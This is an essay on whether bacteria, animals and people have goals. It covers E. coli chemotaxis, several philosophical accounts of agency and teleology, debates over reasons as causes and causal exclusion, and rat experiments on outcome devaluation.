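*E. coli* is about two micrometres long and swims with several flagella, long helical filaments that each have a rotary motor at the base. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run, which typically lasts about a second. When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second before setting off in a new, largely random direction.

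The cell has no means of steering, and the jostling of water molecules turns it off any course within about ten seconds. What varies is how often it tumbles:

1. Receptor proteins on the cell's surface bind molecules of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate.
2. When few receptors have bound any, an enzyme next to them, CheA, is active and causes a small protein, CheY, to pick up a phosphate group.
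3. CheY with its phosphate drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. Another enzyme soon strips the phosphate off, which keeps the signal brief.
4. When more attractant binds, CheA becomes less active, less of the altered CheY reaches the motors, and the cell tumbles less often.
5. Meanwhile, enzymes slowly add methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA active again even though the attractant is still there. Tumbling returns to its usual rate.

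Because of the last step, the cell responds to changes in concentration rather than to its level. The amount of attractant bound to the receptors depends on the current concentration, while the number of methyl groups depends on the concentration a few seconds earlier. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated this in 1972 by quickly mixing bacteria into a solution with more attractant. After mixing, the concentration was the same everywhere, so no direction was better than any other, but for a while the bacteria hardly tumbled as they swam.

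In a gradient, this lengthens the runs towards the food. Suppose, for simplicity, that a bacterium can swim only towards the food or away from it, at 20 micrometres a second, and that each direction is equally likely after a tumble. Runs last an average of 1.5 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it. One run each way takes the bacterium 30 micrometres forward and 20 back, a gain of 10 micrometres in 2.5 seconds. After a minute it is about 240 micrometres closer, more than a hundred times its own length, although half its runs went away from the food.

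Nothing in this circuit seems to represent food or reaching it. The methyl groups record past concentrations, not an outcome. After a disturbance, the circuit returns to a fixed level, much as a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature. But that level is CheA's usual activity, and the circuit has no target concentration of aspartate.

The behaviour also has only part of the pattern that people call goal-directed. The bacterium reaches the food from many starting points and recovers when knocked off course, but it has only one method. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food, and that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still gather where galactose is plentiful. Like the wasp that sealed her empty burrow, these bacteria keep responding in the same way when the response no longer serves its usual end.

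### Agency without thought

The philosopher Fermín Fulda argued in "Natural Agency" (2017) that agency doesn't require thought. He holds that bacteria are too adaptable to be automata but lack a thinking agent's open-ended responsiveness to reasons. In his view, discussions of bacteria tend to offer a false choice between two positions that both assume agency requires thought. What he calls mechanism is the position that bacteria don't think and are therefore automata without agency. (A mechanistic explanation in Machamer and colleagues' sense doesn't imply this.) Intellectualism is the position that bacteria adapt so well to circumstances that they must have minds.

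Fulda's ecological alternative starts from how the whole organism behaves in its surroundings, whatever goes on inside it. Surroundings present a particular creature with opportunities and dangers, which the psychologist James Gibson called affordances. An aspartate gradient is an opportunity for *E. coli* but not for a grain of sand. Fulda counts an organism as an agent if it reliably responds to its affordances in ways that promote its goals.

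In a later paper, *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda sets out how such goals explain. A cheetah is chasing a gazelle. Had the gazelle jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left, and had it gone right, the cheetah would have followed. An amoeba hunting a smaller cell shows the same pattern, though it follows chemical traces and has no legs or brain. In both cases, he thinks, the hunter moved as it did because catching the prey required that movement. Such an explanation implies two claims about what would have happened otherwise:

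- If reaching the goal had required a different movement, the hunter would have made that one.
- If the hunter had had a different goal, it would have done what that goal required.

Fulda follows Aristotle in calling the relation between goal and movement hypothetical necessity, meaning that the movement is necessary given the goal and the circumstances, or at least as good as any other. The relation is not causal, because a cheetah's catch comes after its turn and may never come. It also sets a standard, since a cheetah that turns the wrong way has made a mistake, which a description of its muscles would not reveal. Fulda regards causal and teleological explanations of the same movement as complementary. An explanation by goals also covers cases that no single mechanical explanation does, such as the cheetah and the amoeba, which share no mechanism. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett required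 something close to this of teleological explanations.

So for Fulda, goal language explains what a bacterium does, and doesn't merely describe it. The evidence about *E. coli* supports him only in part. If an experimenter moves the aspartate to the other side of the dish, the bacteria drift there, as a goal-based explanation predicts. But if the goal is food, the prediction fails when the experimenter adds one of Adler's chemicals that attract the bacteria without feeding them. Reaching food would then require ignoring this decoy, and the bacteria don't ignore it. Fulda allows that claims about goals hold only over a range of conditions, other things being equal. A decoy may fall outside that range, but it is hard to say where the range ends without looking at the receptors.

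Fulda's second claim, that an experimenter can keep the circumstances constant and change the goal, is harder to test. It is easy to change a person's goal by offering her a prize for something else. But to change what *E. coli* swims towards, an experimenter has to alter its receptors or signalling proteins, which also changes the mechanism.

Fulda accepts that the ecological account doesn't explain what physically makes something an agent. He would add a second stage, drawn from Álvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, who describe a living cell as a network of parts that produce and maintain one another. This would help distinguish *E. coli* from a guided missile. The missile also corrects its course, but its target matters to its designers, whereas swimming brings the bacterium materials it uses to rebuild itself.

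### Whether mechanism and selection are enough

In "Biological agency" (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argue that biologists don't need the concept of agency. They mainly criticise the claim, which they attribute to Sonia Sultan and others, that organisms have a capacity for self-directed activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. In their view, mechanisms and selection together leave nothing for agency to explain. The mechanism explains how a bacterium reaches food, and selection explains why it has such a mechanism, because bacteria whose tumbling varied with aspartate left more descendants.

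They accept that organisms have goals in some sense, but they distinguish cognitive goals, which only some animals with complex nervous systems have, from biological goal-directedness, which they say is simply adaptation. Their account deals easily with decoys. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently because the shiny surface looks like water to them. Under this account, the egg-laying is goal-directed because it used to put eggs in water, even though it now kills them.

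DiFrisco and Gawne argue that nobody can tell which goal a system has without appealing to selection. A state isn't a goal just because a system reliably reaches it despite disturbances, since animals reliably die and gravity keeps most of them near the ground. Observers can't rely on what seems good for the animal either. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they bleed internally and die soon afterwards, while males that experimenters keep away from females live longer. Observers have to count offspring to find out whether this frantic mating is adaptive.

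Their other main objection is that talk of agency only redescribes what biologists can already explain. When lactose is available and glucose is scarce, *E. coli* switches on the genes for digesting lactose. Two proteins that respond to the sugars account for this switch between two stable states, so calling it a choice adds nothing to the explanation. Heated liquids also switch between stable patterns of flow, and no one credits them with choices. Saying that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing does not help predict when healing will fail. Likewise, a biologist who knew only the goal of bacterial chemotaxis would have no reason to expect that mutants without CheY swim smoothly and never gather at food.

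On this view, goal language is at most a summary. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (*Is Life Just Different?*, 2026) that talk of an organism's decisions is "just a convenient and compact way of referring" to a mechanism. Sultan replied in the same essay that DiFrisco and Gawne had misunderstood her. She regards agency as the outcome of physical processes, without conscious desire, and says biologists can test for it.

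The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. He thinks agency is a phenomenon with its own mechanisms, not an alternative to mechanisms. By analogy, nobody rejects photosynthesis because light-absorbing molecules and electron transfers fully explain it. He adds that selection produces goal-directedness but doesn't explain how it works, just as selection can't explain how vision works without optics. For example, we can't predict which way a particular hare will turn from the fact that foxes evolved to chase hares.

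The last point is correct, but DiFrisco and Gawne assign that question to the study of mechanisms, so it doesn't count against them. It is still disputed whether a single theory could cover pursuit by both foxes and cells. Ball hopes for a theory of how organisms set goals, rank them and settle conflicts between them, so he treats goal language as describing something that still needs an explanation. Quanta Magazine's essay is sympathetic to the idea but concedes that no such theory exists yet, so the critics' demand for a research programme has not been met.

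One of Ball's own examples also shows how easily people see pursuit. He says that a phage chases a bacterium as a fox chases a hare. A phage, if he means the virus, can't swim and drifts until it bumps into a host. His description would suit a white blood cell, which crawls after bacteria.

Fulda has a more fundamental disagreement with the critics, because he treats an organism's present purposes as independent of its evolutionary history. If a freak collision of molecules produced a cell exactly like *E. coli*, it would swim up an aspartate gradient as *E. coli* does, but it would have no ancestors. It would have no goal on DiFrisco and Gawne's account, though it presumably would on Fulda's. This suggests that they are explaining different things. Ancestry can't help explain this cell's swimming, because it makes no difference to where the cell swims next, but it does explain why there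 are so many cells that swim this way.

### Goals as facts and goals as projections

Both sides assume there is a fact about what the bacterium's goal is, if it has one. Samir Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) questions this. Mid-century writers such as Ernst Mayr and Ernest Nagel took it for granted that a tadpole's development, the regulation of body temperature and an animal's migration are all goal-directed, and argued only about why. Mayr's examples included a bacterium swimming towards oxygen. Okasha points out that the explanations of these processes have almost nothing in common. Perhaps people group them together only because each looks as if somebody were aiming at the result. If so, people are projecting goals onto nature.

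Projecting goals onto an organism might be a bias that scientists should get rid of, or a useful fiction. Okasha's example of the harmful kind is the *Portia* spider, which takes long detours to reach its prey and loses sight of it on the way. Experiments show that the spider follows a simple rule, moving at each moment according to whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision. Because it seems to scan the ground first, a researcher might think it plans a route and so misunderstand it.

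Psychologists have found that people readily see purposes in things. In a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, two triangles and a circle move about, and most viewers describe one shape as chasing or helping another. DiFrisco and Gawne take this as evidence of a bias. Ball replies that the film does contain purpose, since Heider and Simmel designed the movements to tell a story, and that viewers are wrong only about where the purpose is. This is fair, but it doesn't help locate the purpose in a bacterium.

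Okasha argues that if goals are facts, they must be facts about what goes on inside a system, because behaviour is compatible with too many goals. A salmon may swim towards a home stream that has dried up, and a marble reliably settles at the bottom of a bowl without aiming to. He doesn't conclude that all goals are projections. He thinks the best candidate for a real goal is an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the end and helps to bring it about. A system might compare its actual condition with the one represented, then change its condition to match.

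By this standard, a rat that stops pressing a lever once the reward has lost its value may well have a goal, and *E. coli* probably doesn't. The bacterium's circuit compares present conditions with recent ones, and neither side of that comparison represents a goal. Someone could argue that the bacterium's genes represent one, but Okasha considers such claims more controversial than claims about representation in brains. If those claims are wrong, saying "the bacterium is looking for food" projects a goal onto it, which is harmless as long as nobody infers that it has a plan.

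Fulda could answer that the bacteria would drift towards the aspartate whether or not anyone was watching. A projectivist can accept that this pattern is real, but it doesn't determine which of its results is the goal. The bacterium reliably reaches aspartate, then absorbs nutrients, then grows and divides.

Selection doesn't pick out a single goal either. Okasha notes that if a behaviour has an effect that leads to another effect, and the second improves survival, then the first does too, so choosing "the" function is partly a matter of convention. He also discusses plankton that rise and sink each day with the light. An experimenter with a lamp would say that their goal is to keep the light around them constant. But the behaviour probably evolved because it helps them avoid predators, and DiFrisco and Gawne would have to count avoiding predators as the goal.

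### Grading systems by how people can influence them

The biologist Michael Levin and the philosopher David Resnik would settle such questions by experiment. According to Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, a system has a goal whenever the tools of goal-based theories, such as control theory or behavioural science, give people a good grip on predicting and controlling it. Systems differ in which tools work. Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) arranges them along an "axis of persuadability":

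- To change what a clock does, one has to rewire it.
- In a simple self-regulating circuit such as a thermostat, one can change the set point.
- One can train many animals with rewards and punishments.
- One can give a person an argument.

Levin and Resnik accordingly call a thermostat an agent, though a very simple one. A lump of granite isn't one, because it doesn't keep to any end or reach one from different starting points. They place a system on the spectrum partly by how little effort and information it takes to get a result from it. Someone who wants *E. coli* at one end of a tube can put aspartate there instead of pushing each cell, and the bacteria will swim towards it. But the bacteria have no set point for food that she could adjust, so to make them seek something else she has to alter their proteins, as with the clock.

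Being easy to control can't be sufficient for having a goal. One press of a button takes a washing machine through an hour of filling, heating and spinning, but the machine may be only a timer that operates valves. A goal-directed machine would also have to correct for disturbances. Levin and Resnik seem to agree, since they say that complexity and appearance prove nothing and that researchers must disturb a system to find out what it can do. They would therefore reject the example of the planning *Portia* spider for the same reason as Okasha. Levin and Joshua Bongard argue in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* (2023) that overestimating agency is no worse than underestimating it, because both make people worse at dealing with the system.

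Levin and Resnik's best evidence comes from tissues. In experiments published in 2017, Levin and colleagues cut flatworms and briefly put them in a drug that blocks the channels between neighbouring cells. Some grew a head at each end, and others grew back normally. But when the researchers cut the normal-looking worms again, in plain water, some of them grew two heads. The drug doesn't alter genes and the worms' shape had not changed, so something else in their bodies had changed what they would build after the next injury. Levin and Resnik describe it as a stored electrical pattern of what the tissue should build, and count it as a mental representation, though not a conscious one.

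DiFrisco and Gawne require that a goal be linked to something detectable apart from the system's behaviour, and a voltage pattern might meet that requirement. But they could still treat the pattern as they treat the bacterium's switch to lactose, as one of two stable states that lead to different results. To establish that the pattern is a represented goal, researchers would have to show that the cells' activity depends on how far the body still differs from the pattern, and that the cells reach the same shape by different means when something blocks the usual one. If they show both, the flatworm, unlike *E. coli*, will belong with the program that stores a description of checkmate.

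Levin and Resnik also argue that although a mechanism can always be found after a discovery, thinking in terms of goals led to the discovery. DiFrisco and Gawne say that thinking in terms of goals and agency has produced no such progress. Even if Levin and Resnik are right about the history, an idea can lead to a discovery without being true of the thing discovered. The chemist August Kekulé, for example, said that a daydream about a snake biting its own tail gave him the ring structure of benzene.

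This would probably not trouble them, since they call their view pragmatist and say that detecting agency depends on the observer. In Okasha's terms, they are closer to treating agency as a useful fiction than as an objective fact, although they also insist that a system that responds to the tools of behavioural science is a genuine subject for it. The drawback is that a system's place on the spectrum depends partly on who is assessing it. An experimenter who does not know that aspartate attracts *E. coli* can move the bacterium only by force, and would place it lower than a colleague who does.

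## When a goal does explanatory work

A woman arrives at work, reads a notice saying that the lift is broken, and takes the stairs to her fourth-floor office. A colleague would say she took the stairs because she wanted to get to her office and couldn't use the lift. A physiologist with enough data could trace the effects of the light reflected from the notice, from her eyes to her leg muscles, without ever mentioning the office. Unlike the bacterium, the woman plainly has a goal, but philosophers disagree about whether that goal helps to explain her climb, given that the physiologist can leave it out.

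### Behaviour that no single mechanism covers

Jonathan Bennett's answer depends on what else the woman would do to reach her office. In *Cognitive ethology*, Bennett (1983) allows an explanation by goals if it covers a class of events that no single mechanistic generalisation covers. If one does cover them, it should replace the explanation by goals, because mechanistic concepts apply more widely.

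A thermostat fails this condition. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, describes one that keeps a room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Its switch closes whenever the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens whenever it rises to 70, and this rule covers everything the thermostat does. One could also say that it wants the room to be at 68 degrees and thinks that closing its switch will warm the room, but Bennett concludes that this explanation is false, though it may be instructive. He would say the same of a chameleon that catches flies, if a simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the movement of the tongue. People who learned of such a mechanism would tend to say "Oh, so that's all it was!", and he takes this reaction as evidence for his condition.

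For Bennett, a generalisation is mechanistic if it links one sensory kind of input, such as a particular smell, to one motor kind of output, such as the contraction of particular muscles. The inputs and outputs may vary in a few measurable respects, as the fly's position does. "Evidence that a leopard is near" is not a sensory kind, because a smell, a shape in the grass and another animal's cry can all provide it. Suppose an animal runs up a tree whenever it smells a leopard. To find out whether its goal is to escape leopards, an observer has to see what it does when there are other signs of a leopard, or when climbing would not help. If it still does something suitable, the goal covers cases that the rule about the smell does not.

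The woman on the stairs passes this test easily. She would also have taken the stairs if a colleague had told her the lift was broken, or if she had pressed the button and nothing had happened. If the stairs had been blocked, she might have used the fire escape. These sights, sounds and movements have little in common except that they bear on how to reach her office. Her goal gives us a single explanation for events that the physiologist would explain one by one, and her colleagues can use it to predict that she will get there somehow.

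Bennett uses the same method to choose between rival goals. When a monkey gives a warning cry, it might want its companions to climb a tree, or it might want them to believe that a leopard is nearby. If the monkey cries only when this will get the others into a tree or keep them there, the simpler goal is enough to explain the cry. To credit the monkey with the more sophisticated goal, observers would have to find that its cries lead to many different responses that have nothing in common except that they suit the presence of a leopard. Bennett doubts that any non-human animal would meet this standard.

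Donald Davidson objected that the condition would let a creature lose its goals merely because scientists discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that the condition depends on whether such a mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still catch them intentionally. Bennett answered that such a creature satisfies the condition if it makes the same movement in response to many different signs of a fly. If it makes that movement in response to only one stimulus, he saw no strong reason to think that thoughts and wants guide it.

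A goal might also summarise an animal's behaviour without explaining it. Bennett imagines a man called Joe who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. By coincidence, they are exactly the cities he knows that have a ward system of government. This pattern doesn't explain why Joe hates Detroit or predict what he will think of the next city with a ward system. Similarly, a freak mutation might give an animal many mechanisms that all happen to bring it food. Bennett therefore adds that a goal explains behaviour only if there is some reason to expect further behaviour that serves it. Natural selection can supply this reason, if it preserved the mechanisms because they brought food. Learning can supply it too. If the woman found the fire escape locked at the top, she would stop using it and look for another way up.

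Dennett (1993) doubted that Bennett's condition marks more than a difference of degree. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, he replied that one theorist's unifying concept is another's "inflationary shorthand for a mere disjunction of tropisms". A critic could claim that the woman has only a list of responses (if there is a notice, take the stairs; if the stairs are blocked, take the fire escape), but we couldn't use that list to predict what she will do in a situation that isn't on it. Dennett accepted Bennett's point that evolution or learning can justify such predictions, and said he could not see how that point differed from his own view.

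The condition doesn't require a system to represent its goal internally. The chess program that works from an enormous table meets both of Bennett's requirements without representing a goal, if its designers chose its many replies because they lead to checkmate. Bennett could accept this, because he presents the requirements as necessary but not sufficient, and he suspected that having beliefs and desires also depends on how a system gets from input to output.

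### Reasons as causes

Suppose the woman also wants to get fitter and knows that climbing stairs would help, but until today she has always taken the lift. Today both goals make the climb reasonable, and both fit much of her other behaviour, but she is climbing only because she wants to reach her office. Bennett's condition doesn't explain what makes this true.

Davidson thought that the difference must be causal. When he published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes of anything. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, he was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus. In the paper, which he reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he sets two conditions for what he calls a primary reason:

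- The agent has a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property, and believes that this action, under a particular description, has the property.
- The attitude and the belief cause the action.

The woman favours actions that will get her to her office, and believes that climbing the stairs is one of them. Her reason depends on what she believes about the lift, so she would climb for the same reason even if an engineer had repaired it and forgotten to take down the notice. The description of the action also matters, because one action can be described in several ways. Her climb may also wake a man dozing on the second-floor landing, but wanting to reach her office is not her reason for waking him.

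She favours getting fitter too, and believes that the climb will help, so only the causal condition separates the two goals. Some of Davidson's opponents said that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a larger pattern of beliefs, aims and social conventions. He agreed that reasons fit actions into such patterns. But the climb fits into a pattern with every reason the woman had, so the pattern doesn't show what we mean when we say she climbed *because* of one of them. Davidson argued that, without a satisfactory alternative, we should take this "because" to be causal.

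One objection is that causes require laws, and no law says that people who want to reach the fourth floor and believe that the lift is broken will climb the stairs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson rejected all strict deterministic laws connecting mental states with physical states or with one another. But we can see that a rock broke a window without knowing a law that predicts which blows will break which windows. Davidson held that a causal claim implies only that some law covers the two events, perhaps under other descriptions. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another, the law that covers them won't mention page numbers. Similarly, the law that covers the woman's climb might mention neither wants nor stairs.

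Other critics argued that wanting to do something can't cause doing it, because a cause must be logically separate from its effect and the two are too closely tied. Davidson replied that such ties depend on how we describe events. "The cause of the climb caused the climb" is true by definition, but the events it mentions are still cause and effect. He added that wants also show in other ways, such as in feelings, and not only in the actions they explain.

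A reason can cause an action without making it intentional, however. In *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, Barry (2009) describes Robyn, who intends to wave her hand to get her cat off a windowsill. The thought of how violently the cat might react unnerves her and her hand shakes. The cat sees this and jumps down. Robyn's intention caused the movement that achieved her goal, but she did not move the cat intentionally. Her case is like that of the man who flinches when somebody yells "flinch, please!", because her hand did not shake in order to carry out her intention. Davidson conceded that it was hard to say in general how a reason must cause an action for it to be intentional.

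Barry argues that this is no reason to give up the causal view, because its rivals have the same difficulty. According to one rival view, it is enough that the agent, while acting, intends to achieve something by that very movement. Barry imagines a hopeless basketball player who throws the ball wildly, intending to score by that throw. An onlooker falls over laughing and hits the switch of a fan, which blows the ball into the hoop. The player had the required intention, but he did not score intentionally. Both sides therefore have to explain how the result must come about.

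### Patterns that a physical description misses

Dennett's account doesn't require the woman's goal to be a separate item in her brain. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that beliefs and goals are real because they are patterns in behaviour, and that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every detail, whether or not anyone can find that description. His simplest example is a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of exceptions can take far fewer. Specifying the position of one exception takes about ten bits, so if nine dots break the rule, the list needs about 90 bits and the rule a few more. If there are too many exceptions, this description is no shorter than sending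 every dot.

He then considers the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It consists of a grid of square cells that turn on and off in steps. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. This rule is enough to predict everything that happens on the grid. Yet one could in principle arrange the cells so that they worked as a chess-playing computer. A self-reproducing machine containing a general-purpose computer would need about 10¹³ cells. Someone who recognised the chess computer could predict its next move by asking what a good player would do, without calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, as someone who knew only the rule would have to.

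The physiologist who knows only the woman's nerves and muscles is in a similar position. He might predict every step of her climb, but he would have to start again tomorrow, when the lift is working and she takes it, because she will use different muscles and different light will enter her eyes. Anyone who knows where her office is and that she wants to be there can predict that she will reach it on both days.

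Dennett argues that beliefs, as he understands them, can explain behaviour as well as predict it. He imagines a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign would draw more people in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning would affect the crowd more than changing its colour or typeface. In his view, anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power, which experimenters can test in the ordinary way by varying one thing at a time.

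Dennett disagrees with Jerry Fodor about what produces such patterns. Fodor thought that the pattern in people's beliefs has to match a pattern of sentence-like structures in their brains. Dennett replies that many small processes can together produce an orderly result, although none of them contains the order. Two people could therefore interpret the woman differently and both be right often enough. One might think she mainly wants to be punctual, and the other that she mainly wants to please her manager. They will sometimes make different predictions, and each will sometimes be wrong and dismiss the error as noise. Dennett thinks that if both do well in the long run, there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them correct. Davidson also accepts that there can be more than one good interpretation, but he compares them to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which are two scales for describing the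 same temperature.

On Dennett's view, Davidson's question of whether the woman climbed to reach her office or to get fitter might have no answer, if both interpretations predicted her behaviour equally well. In practice, one can usually find a situation where their predictions differ.

### Changing the goal alone

The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causal explanation on this kind of test in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, X is a cause of Y if one could change Y by intervening on X, which means changing X without affecting Y by any other route. For goals, the test is whether changing the goal alone would change the behaviour.

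Suppose a colleague phones the woman when she has reached the second floor:

- If he tells her that her morning meeting is now in the café on the ground floor, she turns round.
- If he tells her that the lift is working again, she gets into it.
- If he tells her that it has started to rain, she keeps climbing.

The news about the meeting changes where she wants to go, and the news about the lift changes her belief about how to get there. The remark about the rain is a control. It interrupts her just as much as the other messages, so if she keeps climbing after hearing it, the interruption can't have made her turn round.

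The colleague can also test the two goals that Davidson's theory has to distinguish. If he convinces her that stairs do nothing for her fitness and she keeps climbing, the fitness goal was probably making no difference. But if either goal alone would have made her climb, removing one will change nothing, even if both were contributing. To check for this, he would have to remove each goal on a day when the other was absent.

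The thermostat passes this kind of test, since turning its dial from 68 to 75 degrees keeps the heating on for longer. Bennett can accept this, because the dial setting is part of the single mechanism he describes. He and someone who calls the thermostat goal-directed can agree about what turning the dial would do, but they disagree about whether the setting should be called a goal, and an intervention can't settle that.

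The result of the test also depends on what one holds fixed. As in the tug-of-war, the woman's wish makes no difference once the forces in her legs are fixed, because it has its effect by changing them. Researchers who intervene on the internal states of neural networks similarly have to choose what to hold fixed.

### The exclusion argument

There is one thing that no experimenter can keep fixed. If the state of the woman's brain settles what she wants, nobody can change her goal and leave her brain exactly as it was. The colleague's phone call changes both. Jaegwon Kim, who had argued that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation, concluded that goals are in danger of doing nothing at all. The argument that he developed in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) and other works can be applied to the stairs as follows:

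1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. The movement of the woman's legs is a physical event with a cause, so a physical state of her brain, N, is sufficient for it.
3. Her wanting to reach her office depends on N, but it is a different property from N and from every other physical property.
4. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing else causes it at the same time, unless it is overdetermined, as when two bullets each kill the same man.
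5. The movement of her legs is not overdetermined in this way.
6. So her wanting to reach her office does not cause her legs to move.

Malcolm's argument required the claim that the man on the ladder would have climbed even if he had not wanted his hat, but Kim's allows that if the woman had not wanted to reach her office, her brain would have been in a different state and she would have stayed downstairs. Kim also didn't conclude that people's wants have no effect on what they do. He aimed the argument at philosophers who accept the third premise, and thought beliefs and desires could still affect behavior if they were reduced to the physical states that play their roles.

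Davidson held that each mental event is also a physical event, so if the woman's coming to want something is an event in her brain, it can move her legs. But it may do so only because of its physical properties, and what the brain state is about may make no difference to its effects. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, discusses a comparison by the philosopher Fred Dretske. When a brick made in Hoboken breaks a window, where it was made is irrelevant. Similarly, a shop accepts a $20 bill because of the way it looks, and would accept a good forgery too.

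Dretske answered that meaning can explain why a certain kind of state came to cause a certain kind of movement. For example, a state of the woman's brain might indicate that the lift is broken. Because it indicates this, she learned to go to the stairs whenever she is in that state, though on a given morning its physical properties are enough to move her. Lalor thinks this concedes too much. In his view, explaining why she goes to the office is different from explaining a sequence of leg movements, and going to the office depends on the building as well as her brain. His point about the office is fair, but Kim's argument was about her leg movements, and Lalor doesn't show that her goal causes them.

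A defender of the intervention test can instead reject the fourth premise. N is extremely specific. If a few of the woman's neurons had fired slightly differently, she would have been in another state, N*, but she would still have wanted to reach her office and climbed the stairs. If she had not wanted to reach it, she would not have climbed. Christian List and Peter Menzies argued in 2009 that in such cases the goal makes the difference to the action and the exact brain state does not. If causes are difference-makers, a principle of exclusion can therefore favour the goal over the exact brain state as the cause.

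Michael Baumgartner objected that this doesn't fit the definition of an intervention, because any change to the woman's goal also changes her brain, and the change in her brain might affect her legs by another route. Woodward replied that an experimenter shouldn't have to hold fixed something that can't stay the same when the goal changes. His reply seems reasonable, because that requirement would also exclude familiar causes. Nobody tests whether a room's warmth softens a candle by changing the temperature while keeping the motion of every molecule the same.

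Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit conceded more to Kim. They held that a property can be relevant to an effect without itself producing it, and called explanations that cite such properties program explanations. In one of their examples, a closed glass flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. A particular group of fast-moving molecules produces the crack by hitting a particular spot. The boiling is relevant because it makes it all but certain that some molecules will hit the glass hard enough. If the molecules that broke the glass had missed, others would have cracked it. In the same way, the woman's desire to reach her office ensures that some state of her brain will take her upstairs, although N is the state that moves her legs.

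This won't satisfy someone who wanted the goal itself to cause her to climb the stairs, and Kim could object that it keeps the goal as an explanation but gives it up as a cause. Much depends on what a cause is. If a cause has to produce its effect through a physical process, as a bullet does, N plausibly leaves the goal no causal role. If a cause is something that makes a difference to whether the effect occurs, there is little reason to accept the fourth premise. On either account, the woman would not have climbed the stairs if she had not wanted to reach her office, and a description of N alone doesn't include that information.

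### Devaluing a rat's food

Nobody can phone a rat, but experimenters can change how much it wants a particular food. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did this to find out whether rats press a lever because they want what it produces. Their procedure had three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received another type that did not depend on pressing.
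2. The experimenters then made one of the foods disgusting to each rat by making it ill after eating that food. Some rats came to dislike the food they had earned, and others the food they had received for nothing.
3. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer produced any food.

The rats that had come to dislike the food they had earned pressed less than the others. Illness alone can't explain this, because both groups had been ill and had lost their taste for one food.

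It was important not to give the rats any food in the test, because the disgusting food would have punished them for pressing the lever, and they might have stopped for that reason alone. Since they had never pressed the lever and received something disgusting, to press less they had to combine what they had learned about the lever in the first stage with what they had learned about the food in the second.

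An older theory of learning predicted that devaluing the food would not change how often the rats pressed the lever. In this theory, a reward strengthens the link between a stimulus and a response, so the sight of the lever comes to trigger pressing, but the animal doesn't learn what the response is for. This link, called a habit, contains no information about the food, so it would not weaken if the food later became disgusting. Since the rats did press less, some representation of the food must have been guiding them.

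The result changed with more training. In experiments that Adams published in 1982, some rats had made 100 rewarded lever presses before he devalued the food, and others had made 500. In the test, the rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed less if they had come to dislike the food, but those with 500 pressed about as much whether they disliked it or not.

A briefly trained rat and an overtrained one may make the same movement, but the food explains it in different ways. The food's current value affects whether the first rat presses. For the overtrained rat, the food's value only explains how the habit formed, which is the role Dretske gave to meaning. Similarly, if the lift stays broken for months and the woman's employer then moves her office to the ground floor, she might still climb to the fourth floor one morning out of habit. A colleague who said she was trying to reach her office would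 be describing the climb's former purpose.

Whether an action stays sensitive to the value of its outcome depends on the reward schedule as well as the number of rewards. In 1983, Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared rats trained to press for food on ratio and interval schedules. On a ratio schedule, a rat must press a certain number of times for each reward. If the average is 20 presses, a rat that presses 20 times a minute earns one pellet a minute, and a rat that presses 40 times earns two. On an interval schedule, a press produces food only after some time has passed since the last reward, so pressing twice as fast brings hardly any more food. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in rats trained on the ratio schedule, but not in those trained on the interval schedule. A possible reason is that rats on an interval schedule have less experience of earning more food by pressing more. People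 don't form habits after a fixed number of repetitions either. In 2018, de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation.

Outcome devaluation tests something different from Bennett's condition. A rat pressing one lever in one box makes one kind of movement in response to much the same sights, so it gives little evidence of the variety that Bennett looks for. But if it presses less after the food is devalued, this shows that the food, or something that stands for it, guides the movement. An animal could also respond suitably to many different signs of food through a separate habit for each, and none of these habits would weaken if the food became disgusting.

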